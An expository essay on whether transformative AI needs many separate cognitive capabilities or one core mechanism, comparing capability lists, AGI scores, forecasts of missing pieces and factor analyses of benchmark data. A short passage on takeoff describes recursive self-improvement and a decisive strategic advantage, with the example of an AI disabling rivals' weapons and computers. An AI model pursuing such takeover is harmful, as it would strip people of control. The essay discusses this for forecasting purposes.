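# How Many Cognitive Capabilities Transformative AI Needs, and Whether Building It from Parts Requires a Special Mechanism

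## The question and the terms it depends on

Transformative AI is artificial intelligence that changes the world about as much as the agricultural or industrial revolution did. Forecasters disagree about what such a system would have to contain. Some think general intelligence rests on one core mechanism, so AI could improve abruptly once somebody finds it. Others think general intelligence is a large collection of separate abilities, which engineers can build and improve piece by piece. The economist Robin Hanson and the AI theorist Eliezer Yudkowsky debated a version of this question, and nobody has settled it. The answer affects how much warning the world would get before AI became dangerous.

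The term comes from the grantmaker Open Philanthropy, now Coefficient Giving. Muehlhauser reported in *What Open Philanthropy Means by "Transformative AI"* that most people who encounter the one-line definition misunderstand it. *Some Background on Our Views Regarding Advanced Artificial Intelligence* (Karnofsky, 2016) gives a longer version, with three ways for AI to qualify. AI qualifies if it can do all the necessary work of human scientists in developing a technology that drives such a transition. It also qualifies if it can do, at roughly human cost, the jobs that make up most of the world's full-time employment or more than half of its wages. Finally, it qualifies if it is itself a technology, such as surveillance or autonomous weapons, that drives the transition directly. None of these requires a machine to match people at everything. A system would count if it read the scientific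 literature, formed hypotheses and designed experiments well enough to speed up science as the Scientific Revolution did, even if it could not do physical tasks such as folding laundry.

### A research project from start to finish

Research is a convenient test case because AI systems now do a modest version of it. *Letting AI Formulate the Research Question* (Fujimura, 2026) reports five consecutive runs in which an off-the-shelf coding agent (a language model that can write and run programs) went from no topic to a revised paper. A person set the research area in one or two sentences and gave no research advice after that. The agent worked for 6.5 to 11.7 hours per run before it had a draft, and did its computation on a laptop. One paper was about whether satellite data can screen for changes in tree cover, and another was about how far published weather forecasts determine the chance that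 several places pass a temperature threshold together.

To get that far, the agent had to do at least the following:

- think up questions and choose one (it wrote 77 candidates over the five runs)
- search earlier work, and drop questions that somebody had already answered
- find public data that could settle the question
- plan a comparison, with controls that would expose a false result
- write the code, run it and fix it
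- decide what the numbers supported
- write the paper
- answer a reviewer, a model from a different family that re-ran the analysis and raised 40 problems across the five drafts

This list may be incomplete. We could add more abilities, such as keeping to a plan for ten hours or noticing a dead end. The more interesting suspicion is that the abilities work together only because something else coordinates them.

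One clue is how much of the joining people have to do by hand. *Towards End-to-End Automation of AI Research* (Yamada, Lange and colleagues, 2026) describes an earlier system, The AI Scientist, which wrapped existing language models in elaborate control software with four phases and a branching search over possible experiments. People also picked out the most promising outputs at each stage. One of the three papers submitted scored above the average acceptance threshold at a conference workshop that accepted 70% of submissions. Fujimura wrote no such control software, and instead used a 7,300-word instruction document and two shorter guides. Newer models may be able to do the joining themselves, or detailed written instructions may have replaced the code. Fujimura did not remove parts of the set-up to see what would break, so we can't tell from the runs which explanation is right.

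People can also fill gaps in the list without anyone calling it help. *AI Agent Swarms as Researchers* (2026) tabulates what humans supplied to several research systems. Kosmos received curated data and an objective, while ScientistTwo received problems from published papers, along with datasets and ways to measure success. Fujimura's agent received much less, but the human contribution still mattered. When a new version of its instructions replaced the field of computer science with a hint about societal problems, 14 of the agent's 15 candidate questions in a development run concerned such problems.

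The agent did worst at choosing a question whose answer matters. Only AI reviewers judged its papers, and they rated them at or near workshop standard but low on novelty and generality. Its trouble choosing questions might be one more weak skill, or a sign that it lacks some special mechanism. In the interviews behind *AI Researchers' Views on Automating AI R&D and Intelligence Explosions* (2026), many participants pointed to creativity as the gap, while two said the bottleneck was validation, since AI systems produce ideas easily but have trouble telling the bad ones from the good. Creativity sounds like something that might need its own mechanism, whereas validation sounds more like a skill that one can train and test.

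### Capabilities, modules and discoveries

A capability is something a system can do, defined by the tasks the system succeeds at rather than how it does them. An agent that reliably finds the relevant earlier papers has a capability for literature search, whether it remembers them or queries a database.

Decomposition means splitting a capability into narrower ones that together produce it. *TasteVal* (Jaffe and Sherburn, 2026) splits AI research into implementation (writing code, debugging, running experiments) and what it calls research taste (picking problems, designing experiments, interpreting results). In its test, one agent, the Researcher, proposes experiments and reads reports but never writes experiment code. Another, the Coder, carries out the experiments on a single graphics processor, with a budget of 40 processor-hours. The score compares how much computing the Researcher and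 the best human expert needed to reach the same result. A score of 1 means they needed the same amount, and 2 means the Researcher needed half as much.

Splitting a job can make the result worse, so Jaffe and Sherburn checked for that by having one model, Claude Opus 4.8, do both parts. It scored 0.80 alone and 0.84 as a Researcher working through a Coder. The ratio of the second score to the first was 1.05, with a 95% interval from 0.69 to 1.67, so splitting the job could still cause a moderate loss or gain. A bigger reservation is that every task came with its problem already chosen, so the evidence for a clean split covers only the part of research that was easier for Fujimura's agent.

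The same experiments give some evidence on whether experts have an inventive step that models lack. Jaffe and Sherburn had a language model classify 540 of the models' final submissions, and none contained a structural component that was new to the literature. None of the human experts' submissions did either. Of the experts' submissions, 72% combined published components largely unchanged, 20% followed an existing recipe and 8% modified a component. The best model, Claude Opus 5.5, scored 2.3, well ahead of the best experts, without introducing a new structural component. So on problems of this size, good researchers mostly recombine known parts. That might not be enough for problems that take years.

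A module is a part of a system that does a narrower job than the whole and that one can change or remove with limited effect on the rest. The Coder is an example, since a newer model could replace it without changing the Researcher. Modules may also exist inside a single neural network, where no engineer defined the boundaries and finding them is a research problem.

"How many pieces does transformative AI need?" can mean how many capabilities the system must have, how many internal modules produce them, or how many discoveries researchers still have to make. People easily confuse these counts, but one can be large while another is small.

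In 2016, Karnofsky drew part of the distinction by separating "intellectual functions", such as studying physics or writing a memo, from the "underlying algorithms" that carry them out. In research, for example, reading the literature and spotting an important question might need fundamentally different algorithms. Alternatively, the brain might reuse a small set of algorithms, with small modifications, for activities that only look unrelated. Karnofsky thought the neuroscience and AI of the time were consistent with either possibility.

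One training method can yield many capabilities. Karnofsky cited a 2015 system that learned to play many Atari video games at a human-like level without special tuning for each game. Each game counts as a separate capability, but none required a new discovery. Deep learning, the general technique behind that system, had also brought large gains in image recognition, speech recognition and the board game Go.

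One capability can also draw on many modules. In *Why LLMs Aren't Scientists Yet*, Trehan and Chopra (2026) built a research pipeline from six agent modules that passed files to one another. One module turned hypotheses into detailed experiment plans, and another outlined the paper. The number of modules can vary for the same capability. In Jaffe and Sherburn's comparison, one agent and two agents did about equally well at the same tasks.

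Discoveries are the hardest of the three to count, because the ones that matter have not happened yet. A new capability may need no discoveries. The AI Scientist's builders engineered an end-to-end research system from existing models, without a new way of learning. But a single capability can also depend on many discoveries. *From AGI to ASI* (Genewein, Franklin and colleagues, 2026) notes that the computing needed to train a network to a fixed level of image recognition has fallen about threefold a year since 2012. It attributes such efficiency gains mostly to the combined effect of many small changes, and much less to rare breakthroughs such as the transformer, the network design behind current language models.

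Any count of discoveries also depends on how big a discovery has to be. Karnofsky thought there was a real possibility that deep learning, plus perhaps one to three breakthroughs of similar scope, would be enough for transformative AI. A decade later, Genewein and colleagues listed ingredients that researchers were still trying to add, including much longer working memory, learning that continues after training, and robust decision-making in interactive settings, and classed them as evolutions of the present approach. Forecasters looking at the same research could count these as three missing discoveries, thirty engineering improvements, or no discoveries at all.

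### Two things people call a special mechanism

Here, a special mechanism means a single ingredient, beyond ordinary component skills and their combination, that supposedly makes a system generally intelligent. The wiki page *Secret sauce for intelligence* lists other names for it, such as "one algorithm" and "simple core algorithm". It also describes several claims associated with those names: that only a few big insights remain, that intelligence is simple, that people can understand it, and that it is one narrow technology a team could specialise in, more like a car than a city. Some of these claims could be true without the others. For example, intelligence could be simple without any big insights remaining, because researchers might already have found the mechanism.

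Steven Byrnes defends a strong version in *Foom & Doom 1* (2025). He holds that there is a "simple(ish) core of intelligence" that language models lack and nobody has yet discovered, and he offers the human brain as proof that it exists.

People also invoke a special mechanism to explain rapid gains, usually a growth process such as recursive self-improvement. This is a loop in which AI improves AI, and the improved AI makes the next improvement. For example, an AI might find a cheaper way to train its successor, which then finds a still cheaper way to train the next one. Genewein and colleagues describe three routes to such improvement: better code and designs, better data for training the next generation, and better division of labour among groups of AI agents.

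The loop and the ingredient could each exist without the other. An ordinary bundle of research skills would be enough to start the loop if it were good enough at AI research. Byrnes guesses that only 0 to 30 person-years of work would separate the first impressive results of the new approach from superintelligence, so he expects a very sharp jump even if AI never improves itself. The research group AI Impacts also treats "one algorithm" and "intelligence explosion" as separate arguments in *Likelihood of discontinuous progress around the development of AGI*, where AGI, artificial general intelligence, means roughly human-level ability across a very broad range of mental tasks. Evidence for one is therefore weak evidence for the other. For example, AI writing more and more of a laboratory's code is relevant to the loop but tells us little about whether thought has a core. The term "special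 mechanism" is best kept for the ingredient.

### Why forecasters care

Takeoff is the period in which AI goes from roughly human-level to far beyond it. If AI matched a typical office worker one January and outperformed organisations of thousands of experts by the next, takeoff would have lasted a year. A discontinuity is a single advance worth many years of progress at the earlier rate. In an example from AI Impacts, one advance in computer chess in 2007 was worth a little over five years of previous progress. A takeoff can be fast without any discontinuity, because a feedback loop can speed up progress through many small advances.

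Both matter partly because the gap could give the leader a decisive strategic advantage, which is a lead large enough to allow complete world domination. For example, a company would have one if its AI could disable every rival's weapons and computers before anyone could respond. AI Impacts suggests that such an advantage arguably requires a large discontinuity, presumably because steady progress would leave competitors close behind.

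Forecasts of how suddenly transformative AI will arrive depend partly on how many discoveries are still missing. *Artificial General Intelligence Forecasting and Scenario Analysis* (2026) calls a related question, whether larger versions of existing methods will reach AGI or fundamentally new approaches are necessary, arguably the central disagreement in the field. A single missing discovery suggests a sudden arrival, since whoever made it would gain everything it unlocked at once, while many small ones suggest a gradual arrival, in which half-finished systems are visible and governments and rivals have time to react. Both inferences need testing, because researchers might find the key idea early and then wait years for hardware cheap enough to run it, and a system with a hundred parts may do nothing useful until it has the last one.

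## How many capabilities are on the lists, and how many are missing

Several research groups have tried to list the abilities that make up general intelligence. Two prominent lists have ten items and another has nine, but these similar counts reflect little agreement, because the items differ and each group chose how finely to divide them. Forecasters can still use the lists to ask which abilities AI systems lack and how long those might take to develop.

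### How three lists were made

*A Definition of AGI* (Hendrycks, Song and colleagues, 2025) defines AGI as AI that matches or exceeds a well-educated adult in both the range of mental tasks it can handle and its skill at them. To make this testable, the paper takes its list of capabilities from Cattell-Horn-Carroll theory, a leading account of human mental abilities. Psychologists built the theory over more than a century by giving people varied tests and grouping the tests on which the same people tend to do well. The list has ten components, including general knowledge, mathematics, on-the-spot reasoning (solving unfamiliar kinds of problem) and working memory (holding information in mind and changing it). Each component covers a set of tasks. To test long-term memory storage, for example, an evaluator might ask the AI to recall an address the user gave earlier that day.

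Burnell, Yamamori and colleagues (2026), in *Measuring Progress Toward AGI*, drew more widely for Google DeepMind, using laboratory experiments, brain imaging and studies of patients. Eight of their ten "faculties" are basic building blocks:

- perception
- generation (producing text, speech or actions)
- attention
- learning
- memory
- reasoning
- metacognition (knowing and monitoring one's own thinking)
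- executive functions (such as planning and holding back a habitual response)

The other two, problem solving and social cognition, are combinations of those eight, so a strict count is eight. Burnell and colleagues would compare a system with a sample of adults on each faculty separately, without an overall score. A system might beat 90% of people at reasoning but 20% at learning. Their paper profiles only hypothetical systems, and they warn that good tests are scarce for attention, learning, metacognition and social cognition.

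The OECD (2025), an organisation of mostly wealthy countries, developed nine AI Capability Indicators to help policymakers compare AI with human skills. They cover language, social interaction, problem solving, creativity, metacognition and critical thinking, knowledge and memory, vision, manipulation of objects, and robotic intelligence. Each scale runs from level 1, for problems that AI solved long ago, to level 5, for everything a human can do in that area. The project took five years, and 32 experts wrote the technical chapters while another 25 reviewed them. The number of indicators still isn't firm, since the *OECD AI Capability Indicators Technical Report* (Bortolaso, 2025) lists ten, adding consciousness.

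The OECD's experts put AI at level 2 or 3 on all nine scales as of November 2024, but they based those ratings on different systems. The level 3 example for creativity is AlphaZero, a game-playing program from 2017, while language models were typically at level 2. For manipulation, the typical leading system was a robotic arm in a tightly controlled factory. Nobody had built a single system with all nine ratings, and doing so would have meant joining very different technologies.

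### Where two lists of ten disagree

The table matches each component from *A Definition of AGI* with the nearest place in DeepMind's list.

| Hendrycks and colleagues | Nearest place in Burnell and colleagues |
|---|---|
| General knowledge | Part of memory |
| Reading and writing | Split between perception and generation |
| Mathematics | Parts of reasoning and problem solving |
| On-the-spot reasoning | Spread over reasoning, problem solving, executive functions and social cognition |
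| Working memory | Part of executive functions |
| Long-term memory storage | Learning and memory |
| Long-term memory retrieval | Memory, with metacognition for knowing what one doesn't know |
| Visual processing | Part of perception |
| Auditory processing | Split between perception and generation |
| Speed | Not a faculty |

None of the ten components in *A Definition of AGI* matches a whole faculty in the later list by Burnell and colleagues at DeepMind. Speed makes up a tenth of the score in *A Definition of AGI*, but Burnell and colleagues measure it separately because it depends partly on hardware and network connections. They count attention and metacognition as whole faculties, while the earlier list has no separate component for either. Hendrycks and colleagues give points for generating images in *A Definition of AGI*, but Burnell and colleagues leave it out and mention it as something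 AI can do that people can't.

These choices affect which systems look close to general intelligence. Planning is worth one point out of 100 in *A Definition of AGI*, so a system that could not plan at all could in principle score 99. Theory of mind, the ability to work out what other people believe and want, is worth two points. A system that was brilliant at mathematics but had no social sense would therefore look much better on that list than on DeepMind's.

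The items also overlap within each list. Hallucination, the tendency of language models to state false things fluently, appears on several of the OECD's scales. The OECD's experts expect a fix only at level 5 of the knowledge scale, but they put critical evaluation of one's own knowledge at level 3 of the metacognition scale. A single advance against hallucination could therefore raise several ratings, so a forecaster who treated each low rating as a separate problem would count too many problems.

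### One ability, ten or more than eighty

The theory of human cognition behind *A Definition of AGI* has no single number of abilities either. *A minimal dynamical model of human-AI cognitive coevolution* (Jolakoski, Trajanov and colleagues, 2026) counts three layers in the theory: one general factor, 16 broad abilities and more than 80 narrow ones. The general factor is a statistical dimension representing what scores on many different tests have in common. *A Definition of AGI* (Hendrycks and colleagues) reduces the broad layer to ten components and splits them into 47 separately scored abilities. Speed has ten of these, including reading speed and reaction time, while long-term memory retrieval has two.

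Lists made for other purposes have different numbers of entries. *Using Profiles of Cognitive Capability to Assess AI Suitability for Workplace Tasks* (Prunty, Tešić and colleagues, 2026) uses 18 capabilities in four families to predict where an AI system will fail at office work. *Defining AI Agents* (Lassiter and Bent, 2026) uses five dimensions to describe how far a system acts as an agent. These counts can all be right, because a subject can be divided into a few broad categories or many narrow ones.

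Lists of what AI lacks have the same problem. One common entry is sample efficiency, the ability to learn from few examples. *35 thoughts about AGI and 1 about GPT-5* suggests that this label probably covers a "complex tangle of capabilities". The paper's examples include learning to drive in a few dozen hours, learning a new job, and seeing the trick that solves a hard mathematical problem. One training method might supply all of these, or each might need its own.

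A list of capabilities would be most useful for forecasting if it counted abilities separately only when they need separate research programmes. Abilities that improve together whenever researchers make one kind of advance would count as one, however different they look to a user. None of the lists divides abilities this way, although correlations between test scores give some evidence about which ones belong together.

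### Why a list modelled on people can mislead

Transformative AI may not need every ability on a list of human abilities, since Karnofsky's definition does not require a machine to match people at everything. For example, an AI scientist could work without being able to keep a musical beat or react quickly to a sound, although both earn points in *A Definition of AGI*. Hendrycks and colleagues accept this. They define AGI separately from "Recursive AI", which could carry out all AI research and development without people, and from AI that could engineer a pandemic. They say that either could arrive before or after AGI.

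A machine may also reach the same result in another way. Current systems can make up for poor long-term memory by processing a huge amount of text at once or by searching a database. Hendrycks and colleagues call such workarounds "capability contortions" and argue that they make systems look more general than they are, use a lot of computing, and fail on tasks that need weeks of accumulated context. I think the third problem matters more for transformative AI than the first two. A scientist with amnesia and an excellent notebook could still do useful science, provided the notebook remained usable over a long project.

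Whether the notebook counts as memory depends on what one tests. Burnell and colleagues would test the whole system, including its built-in tools, because developers often don't disclose how the parts work and may be unable to separate them. But a model would then seem more intelligent whenever it got better tools. If it can search the internet during a history test, for example, the test measures searching rather than memory.

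An AI with a perfect score might also not be transformative. *A Definition of AGI* leaves out physical skills and economically valuable specialised know-how, and a score of 100% represents a highly proficient educated adult, not a leading chip designer or virologist. Millions of cheap copies of such an adult might still transform the economy, depending on their number and cost, which none of the lists measures.

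Lists based on human tests can also easily miss abilities that almost every adult has, such as remembering what one has been working on all week, because psychologists designed most of those tests to measure differences between people. Prunty and colleagues point out that employers can assume every adult applicant has the same basic abilities to perceive, reason and communicate, and test only for what differs. Nobody can assume that about an AI system. In *Do we already have AGI?*, Todd suspects that a system could reach 100% and still fall short of AGI because some of the missing abilities are hard to turn into a benchmark.

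Prunty and colleagues asked 410 employees in six occupational areas which of the 18 capabilities mattered for their work, and the answers converged on a shared core. This gives some support for using short lists for ordinary jobs, but it is weaker evidence about frontier research, where a rare ability may matter more than the common ones.

### The scores, and what an average hides

*A Definition of AGI* adds up points to get an AGI score out of 100. Each component is worth ten points, divided in fixed amounts among its narrow abilities. In on-the-spot reasoning, induction (working out a rule from examples) is worth four points, deduction and theory of mind are worth two each, and planning and adaptation are worth one each. Hendrycks and colleagues admit that other weights would be reasonable. They scored two OpenAI models, GPT-4 from 2023 and GPT-5 from 2025.

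| Component (10 points each) | GPT-4 | GPT-5 |
|---|---|---|
| General knowledge | 8 | 9 |
| Reading and writing | 6 | 10 |
| Mathematics | 4 | 10 |
| On-the-spot reasoning | 0 | 7 |
| Working memory | 2 | 4 |
| Long-term memory storage | 0 | 0 |
| Long-term memory retrieval | 4 | 4 |
| Visual processing | 0 | 4 |
| Auditory processing | 0 | 6 |
| Speed | 3 | 3 |
| **Total** | **27** | **57** |

Fixing the list beforehand prevents a developer from passing by pointing to a model's best subjects. *Definitional alignment before capability alignment* (2026) makes this point and adds that neither system passes if AGI requires matching an educated adult across the whole profile.

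In August 2026, the website where Hendrycks and colleagues publish these scores still listed only GPT-4 and GPT-5, so no 2026 model has an official score. Todd guesses that GPT-5.4, running as an agent with suitable software around it, would do better than GPT-5, especially on memory, but doubts that it would reach 100% on every component. Epoch AI, a research group, has a newer index that combines many benchmarks. GPT-4 scores 126 on it, GPT-5 scores 150, and Claude Fable 5, from June 2026, scores about 162. The gain since GPT-5 is about half the gain from GPT-4 to GPT-5, and it took about a third of the time. But this index can't be converted into an AGI score, and it can't be used to tell whether long-term memory is still at zero.

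Any single overall score can hide a missing capability. A system with full marks on nine components and zero on memory storage would score 90%, but it would forget each day's work by the next morning. Hendrycks and colleagues give this example and recommend publishing the score for each component.

Fourati (2025), in *A Coherence-Based Measure of AGI*, proposes a stricter way of combining the scores. An ordinary average lets strength in one component make up fully for weakness in another. Fourati replaces it with a family of averages:

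M(p) = ((s₁ᵖ + s₂ᵖ + … + s₁₀ᵖ) / 10)^(1/p)

Here s₁ to s₁₀ are the component scores, and p sets how far strengths can offset weaknesses. When p is 1, the formula gives the ordinary average. As p approaches 0, it becomes the geometric mean, which is the tenth root of the product of the ten scores. When p is −1, it gives the harmonic mean, which is most sensitive to the lowest scores. Fourati's final measure averages the results over all values of p from −1 to 1.

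In Fourati's version, GPT-5 scores 58% on the ordinary average (one point above the published total), 16% on the geometric mean, about 0% on the harmonic mean and 24% overall. GPT-4 scores 7% overall. Fourati also calculated that raising GPT-5's memory storage score alone from 0 to 30% would raise the ordinary average by only three points, but the geometric mean from 16% to about 55%.

The direction of that result is convincing, but the exact figures are not. Any geometric mean that includes a zero is itself zero, so Fourati's formula replaces GPT-5's zero with a floor of one millionth of full marks. With a floor of 1% instead, the geometric mean would be about 39% and the overall figure about 36%. The result therefore depends heavily on the choice of floor. The formula also treats every component as equally essential, so it would lower a deaf system's score as much as that of a system without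 memory. That may suit a definition of human-like generality, but a deaf system could still do most scientific research.

### Forecasts that count what is missing

GPT-5 fell short on eight of the ten components. In *AGI's Last Bottlenecks*, Khoja and Hiscott (2025) sorted the gaps by whether closing each would take ordinary research and engineering, a "standard breakthrough" on the scale of OpenAI's first reasoning models in 2024, or a "paradigm shift" on the scale of the transformer. They concluded that a single standard breakthrough, in continual learning, plus ordinary engineering might be enough. Continual learning is the ability to keep learning from experience after training ends, which *A Definition of AGI* scores as long-term memory storage. Khoja, a co-author of that definition, gave a 50% chance that a company would publicly release a model scoring above 95% by the end of 2028,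 and an 80% chance by the end of 2030. In a later note on the essay, he wrote that newer models had strengthened his confidence in those dates.

Part of their argument is that some gaps share a cause. Leading models scored 15 to 40 points higher on a visual IQ test when the puzzles were given as text instead of images, so their apparent weakness in reasoning was probably a weakness in vision, and better vision would fix both. Their sorting is still a judgement, and others disagree with parts of it. Yann LeCun, for example, has argued that understanding how the physical world behaves may need more fundamental advances.

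Older lists show how such counts can become outdated. In *Human Compatible* (2019), the computer scientist Stuart Russell named several breakthroughs that human-level AI still needed: language and common sense, cumulative learning of concepts and theories, discovering useful high-level actions, and managing one's own mental activity. Six years later, GPT-5 got full marks for common sense and for reading and writing. The other three are harder to judge. Fujimura's agent could organise many hours of research, which involves high-level actions and some control over what to think about next, but it did not keep learning as a scientist does over a career. Language models made progress on several of Russell's items without a separate breakthrough for each, so his list was a better guide to which problems were hard than to how many discoveries they would take.

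Ege Erdil, a researcher who expects AI to take decades to replace most human labour, based a 2025 argument on past capability "unlocks". The method is to count the major new abilities that AI gained over a past period, estimate how many remain, and project from the earlier pace. Its advantage over a bare list of gaps is that it uses history. But, as with discoveries, the count depends on how big an advance must be to qualify as an unlock. Counting translation, summarising and programming as three unlocks instead of one makes the past pace look faster, though the list of what remains would probably grow as well. The method works only if the forecaster applies the same threshold to past and future unlocks.

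Leaders of AI laboratories have talked about memory too, but they disagree about how much is missing, as remarks from August 2025 collected by Khoja and Hiscott show. Demis Hassabis of Google DeepMind named memory as a key missing capability. Sam Altman of OpenAI, discussing the coming GPT-6, said that people want memory. Dario Amodei of Anthropic thought that ideas "very close to the ideas we have now" might deliver continual learning, for instance by updating a model's weights (the numbers that training adjusts) while the model works. If Amodei is right, the biggest item on the list of missing capabilities may not need a large discovery.

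By late 2026 the gaps had closed unevenly:

- **Visual puzzles** have improved most. On ARC-AGI-2, a test in which one infers a rule from a few coloured grids, GPT-5's best version scored about 18%, according to Fourati. Doroshenko (2026), in *AI Benchmark Digest*, recorded 85% for GPT-5.5 in April 2026. By August, GPT-5.6 Sol had reached 92%, according to Green Flag Digital's *Top AI Models and LLM Leaderboards* (2026). Khoja and Hiscott had expected ordinary engineering to manage this.
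- **Hallucination** has not gone away. The testing company Artificial Analysis (2026) found that GPT-5.5 gave more correct answers than any earlier model on its knowledge test but trailed the best models on hallucination. Most of its gain over GPT-5.4 came from knowing more.
- **Understanding the physical world** remains patchy. In 2025 the best models did only slightly better than chance at judging whether a video was physically plausible. Prunty and colleagues found that object permanence (knowing that a hidden object still exists) was among the weakest capabilities of the six systems they tested, along with action planning.
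- **Original research** has narrowed as a gap. Todd still counted it among the weaknesses in early 2026, but Jaffe and Sherburn later found Claude Opus 5.5 well ahead of their best human experts at designing experiments, on problems that somebody else had chosen.
- **Continual learning** is still open. Forrester's *AGI Has Arrived, But It's Just Barely Competent* (2026) declares that AGI is here, on the consultancy's own definition, but concedes that today's models do not adapt to a user's preferences over months.

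So far, Khoja and Hiscott's sorting fits the record fairly well, since the item they thought needed a breakthrough has progressed least. But one year is a short test, and high scores on a famous benchmark may partly reflect how hard companies worked on that benchmark.

### Five missing pieces, in sequence or in parallel

Even a correct count of missing pieces doesn't give a date, because researchers may work on several at once. Suppose five are missing and each takes two years on average. 80,000 Hours' *Will we have AGI by 2030?* loosely supports the two-year figure, reporting that new drivers of AI progress have come along every couple of years. Suppose also that the time for each piece follows an exponential distribution, which means that the chance of finishing it in the next month doesn't depend on how long people have already tried.

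If each piece has to wait for the one before it, the average total is 5 × 2 = 10 years. If researchers can work on all five from the start, the average is much shorter. With five efforts running, the wait for any one of them to succeed averages 2/5 of a year. Four then remain, and the next success takes 2/4 of a year on average, followed by 2/3, 2/2 and finally 2/1. The total is

2 × (1/5 + 1/4 + 1/3 + 1/2 + 1) ≈ 4.6 years.

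The last piece alone accounts for two of those years. The chance of having all five pieces within five years is about 65% if the work proceeds in parallel, but only 11% if it proceeds in sequence. Doubling the list to ten pieces would double the sequential time to 20 years but lengthen the parallel time only to about 5.9 years. So the exact number of missing pieces matters less to a forecaster who thinks the work can proceed in parallel.

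The parallel figure rests on several assumptions:

- The list is complete, and transformative AI needs every piece on it.
- The pieces are independent, so progress on one neither helps nor delays another.
- There are enough researchers and computers to pursue all five at full speed.
- Joining the finished pieces takes no extra time.
- The pace stays constant, although AI that helps with research could speed it up.

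The assumption of a constant chance of success is also questionable. It suits a discovery that depends on one sudden idea. Russell's book gives the example of the neutron chain reaction, which Leo Szilard thought of in September 1933, the day after Ernest Rutherford dismissed the idea of getting useful energy from atoms. The assumption suits ordinary engineering less well, because a team that has finished 80% of a project is usually closer to the end than one that has just started.

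The pieces are also unlikely to be equally hard. If four take two years each on average and continual learning takes six, the average time to develop all five in parallel rises from 4.6 to about 7.4 years. If one discovery supplied all five, the average would fall to two years.

The result also depends on how finely the forecaster divides the work. If each two-year piece is split into two one-year pieces, the sequence still takes ten years, but the parallel average drops from 4.6 years to 2.9. The work is the same, and the forecast is shorter only because the forecaster assumes that both halves of every piece can be done at once.

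## What correlated test scores say about the number of abilities

Forecasters would benefit from a way of dividing abilities that didn't rest on anyone's judgement. One candidate is the method psychologists use to group tests on which the same people do well. If good readers also tend to be good at arithmetic, for example, reading and arithmetic tests may draw on the same ability. Researchers have applied this method to AI models, and most have found a single dominant dimension. Quite different arrangements of abilities can produce the same statistics, so this finding doesn't establish that there is one general mechanism.

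### From a table of correlations to a few dimensions

Suppose 100 models each take ten tests. The correlation between two tests is 1 if the scores on one perfectly predict the scores on the other, and 0 if they don't help predict them. It is negative if models that do well on one tend to do badly on the other. Ten tests make 45 pairs, which gives a table of 45 correlations.

Factor analysis is a family of methods for summarising such a table with a few dimensions. A close relative, principal component analysis, starts by finding the weighted sum of test scores that captures as much as possible of the differences between models. That sum is the first component. The second component captures as much as possible of what remains, and so on. If there are k tests and every pair has the same correlation r, the first component's share of the variance (the total amount by which scores differ, with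 all tests on the same scale) is

share = (1 + (k − 1) × r) / k

With ten unrelated tests the share is 10%, no more than a single test would capture. If the ten tests correlate at 0.5, it is 55%. The share also falls as the number of tests rises, from 75% with two tests to about 50% with a hundred at the same correlation of 0.5, so studies with few tests tend to report larger shares.

Researchers often use parallel analysis to decide how many dimensions to keep. They shuffle each test's scores among the models, which removes any real connection between tests. They then keep only the dimensions that explain more of the variation in scores than the corresponding dimensions in the shuffled data.

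In human testing, the first dimension is the general factor, or g. Charles Spearman proposed it in 1904 after noticing that people's scores on very different mental tests correlate positively. It typically accounts for 40–60% of the variance in scores, according to *Individual Differences in Attention and Intelligence*, and it predicts school results, income and health. It also depends little on which tests are used. Krakauer (2026), in *The Rise and Fall of G in AGI*, cites research in which separately designed sets of tests gave general factors that correlated above 0.95. *Genetic variation, brain, and intelligence differences* calls the cause of g a mystery.

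### One dimension or several in AI models

Early studies of language models disagreed about the number of abilities. Burnell, Hao and colleagues (2023), in *Revealing the structure of language model capabilities*, found three factors, which they interpreted as comprehension, reasoning and language modelling (predicting the next word). Models tuned to follow instructions tended to be better at reasoning (a correlation of 0.44) but worse at language modelling (−0.50), so these two abilities did not always rise together. But the study covered only 29 models, most of them from GPT-3's generation, and the three-factor model fitted the data poorly by the usual standards.

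A year later, Ruan, Maddison and Hashimoto (2024), in *Observational Scaling Laws and the Predictability of Language Model Performance*, found one dimension much larger than the rest, a weighted average of all their tests. The second dimension emphasised mathematics and coding, and the third mainly programming. Using these dimensions and only models weaker than GPT-3.5, they accurately predicted how well GPT-4 would do as an agent.

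Later work used more models or harder tests. Haznitrama, Ardi and Oh (2026), in *A Neuropsychologically Grounded Evaluation of LLM Cognitive Abilities*, analysed ten widely used benchmarks, and Kearns (2026), in *Quantifying construct validity in large language model evaluations*, used thousands of models from a public leaderboard. Epoch AI's *Benchmark Scores = General Capability + Claudiness* examined what remains of benchmark scores after removing the main dimension.

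| Study | Models | Tests | Result |
|---|---|---|---|
| Burnell, Hao and colleagues | 29 | 27 | Three factors, with 33%, 31% and 17% of the variance |
| Ruan and colleagues | 77 | 8 | First component nearly 80%, first three about 97% |
| Epoch AI | Those with at least 8 scores | Benchmarks from 2023 onwards | First component about half, second borderline |
| Haznitrama and colleagues | 156 | 10 | One factor, 75% |
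| Krakauer | 19 | 5 | One component, 90% |
| Kearns | 4,395 | 19 | Five factors, one of them dominant in the raw scores |

Most of these results are close to one big dimension plus some small ones, and the studies disagree mainly about whether the small ones are real. *ADELE technical blog* attributes the disagreement to the choice of models and tests, but the scale of the scores also matters. In Kearns's raw data, one factor made up 72% of the variance that the five factors explained. Kearns then converted the scores to a scale that allows for lucky guesses and for the way scores flatten out near 0% and 100%. On that scale there were two large factors, with 41% and 37% of the explained variance.

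Epoch AI publishes a single index of model ability. Its method, from *A Rosetta Stone for AI Benchmarks* (2025), gives each benchmark a difficulty and each model one level of ability, much as a chess site can rate both puzzles and players. The index therefore assumes one dimension, so its existence can't show that there is only one. The evidence for one dimension is that a model's single number predicts its actual scores well. Epoch AI also found a median correlation of 0.79 between benchmarks in the same category and 0.68 between benchmarks in different ones, so a model's rank on a maths test predicts its rank on a coding test nearly as well as it predicts its rank on another maths test.

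Epoch AI's second component captures part of the small variation in scores that the main dimension leaves. Models score high on it if they are good at operating a computer over many steps but poor at vision and very hard mathematics. A colleague of the analyst recognised this pattern as that of Anthropic's Claude models, which took the top five places. Anthropic had concentrated on coding agents, and its models had not become exceptional at advanced mathematics as a side effect. This suggests that some abilities need separate work, but the evidence is modest because the component was barely distinguishable from noise.

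Krakauer thinks the general factor has been weakening. It explained 92% of the variance on five benchmarks among models released between March 2023 and March 2024, but 77% among those released in the following six months. Krakauer attributes the drop to laboratories no longer following the same recipe and beginning to specialise. However, each period included only seven models, and no second dimension passed parallel analysis.

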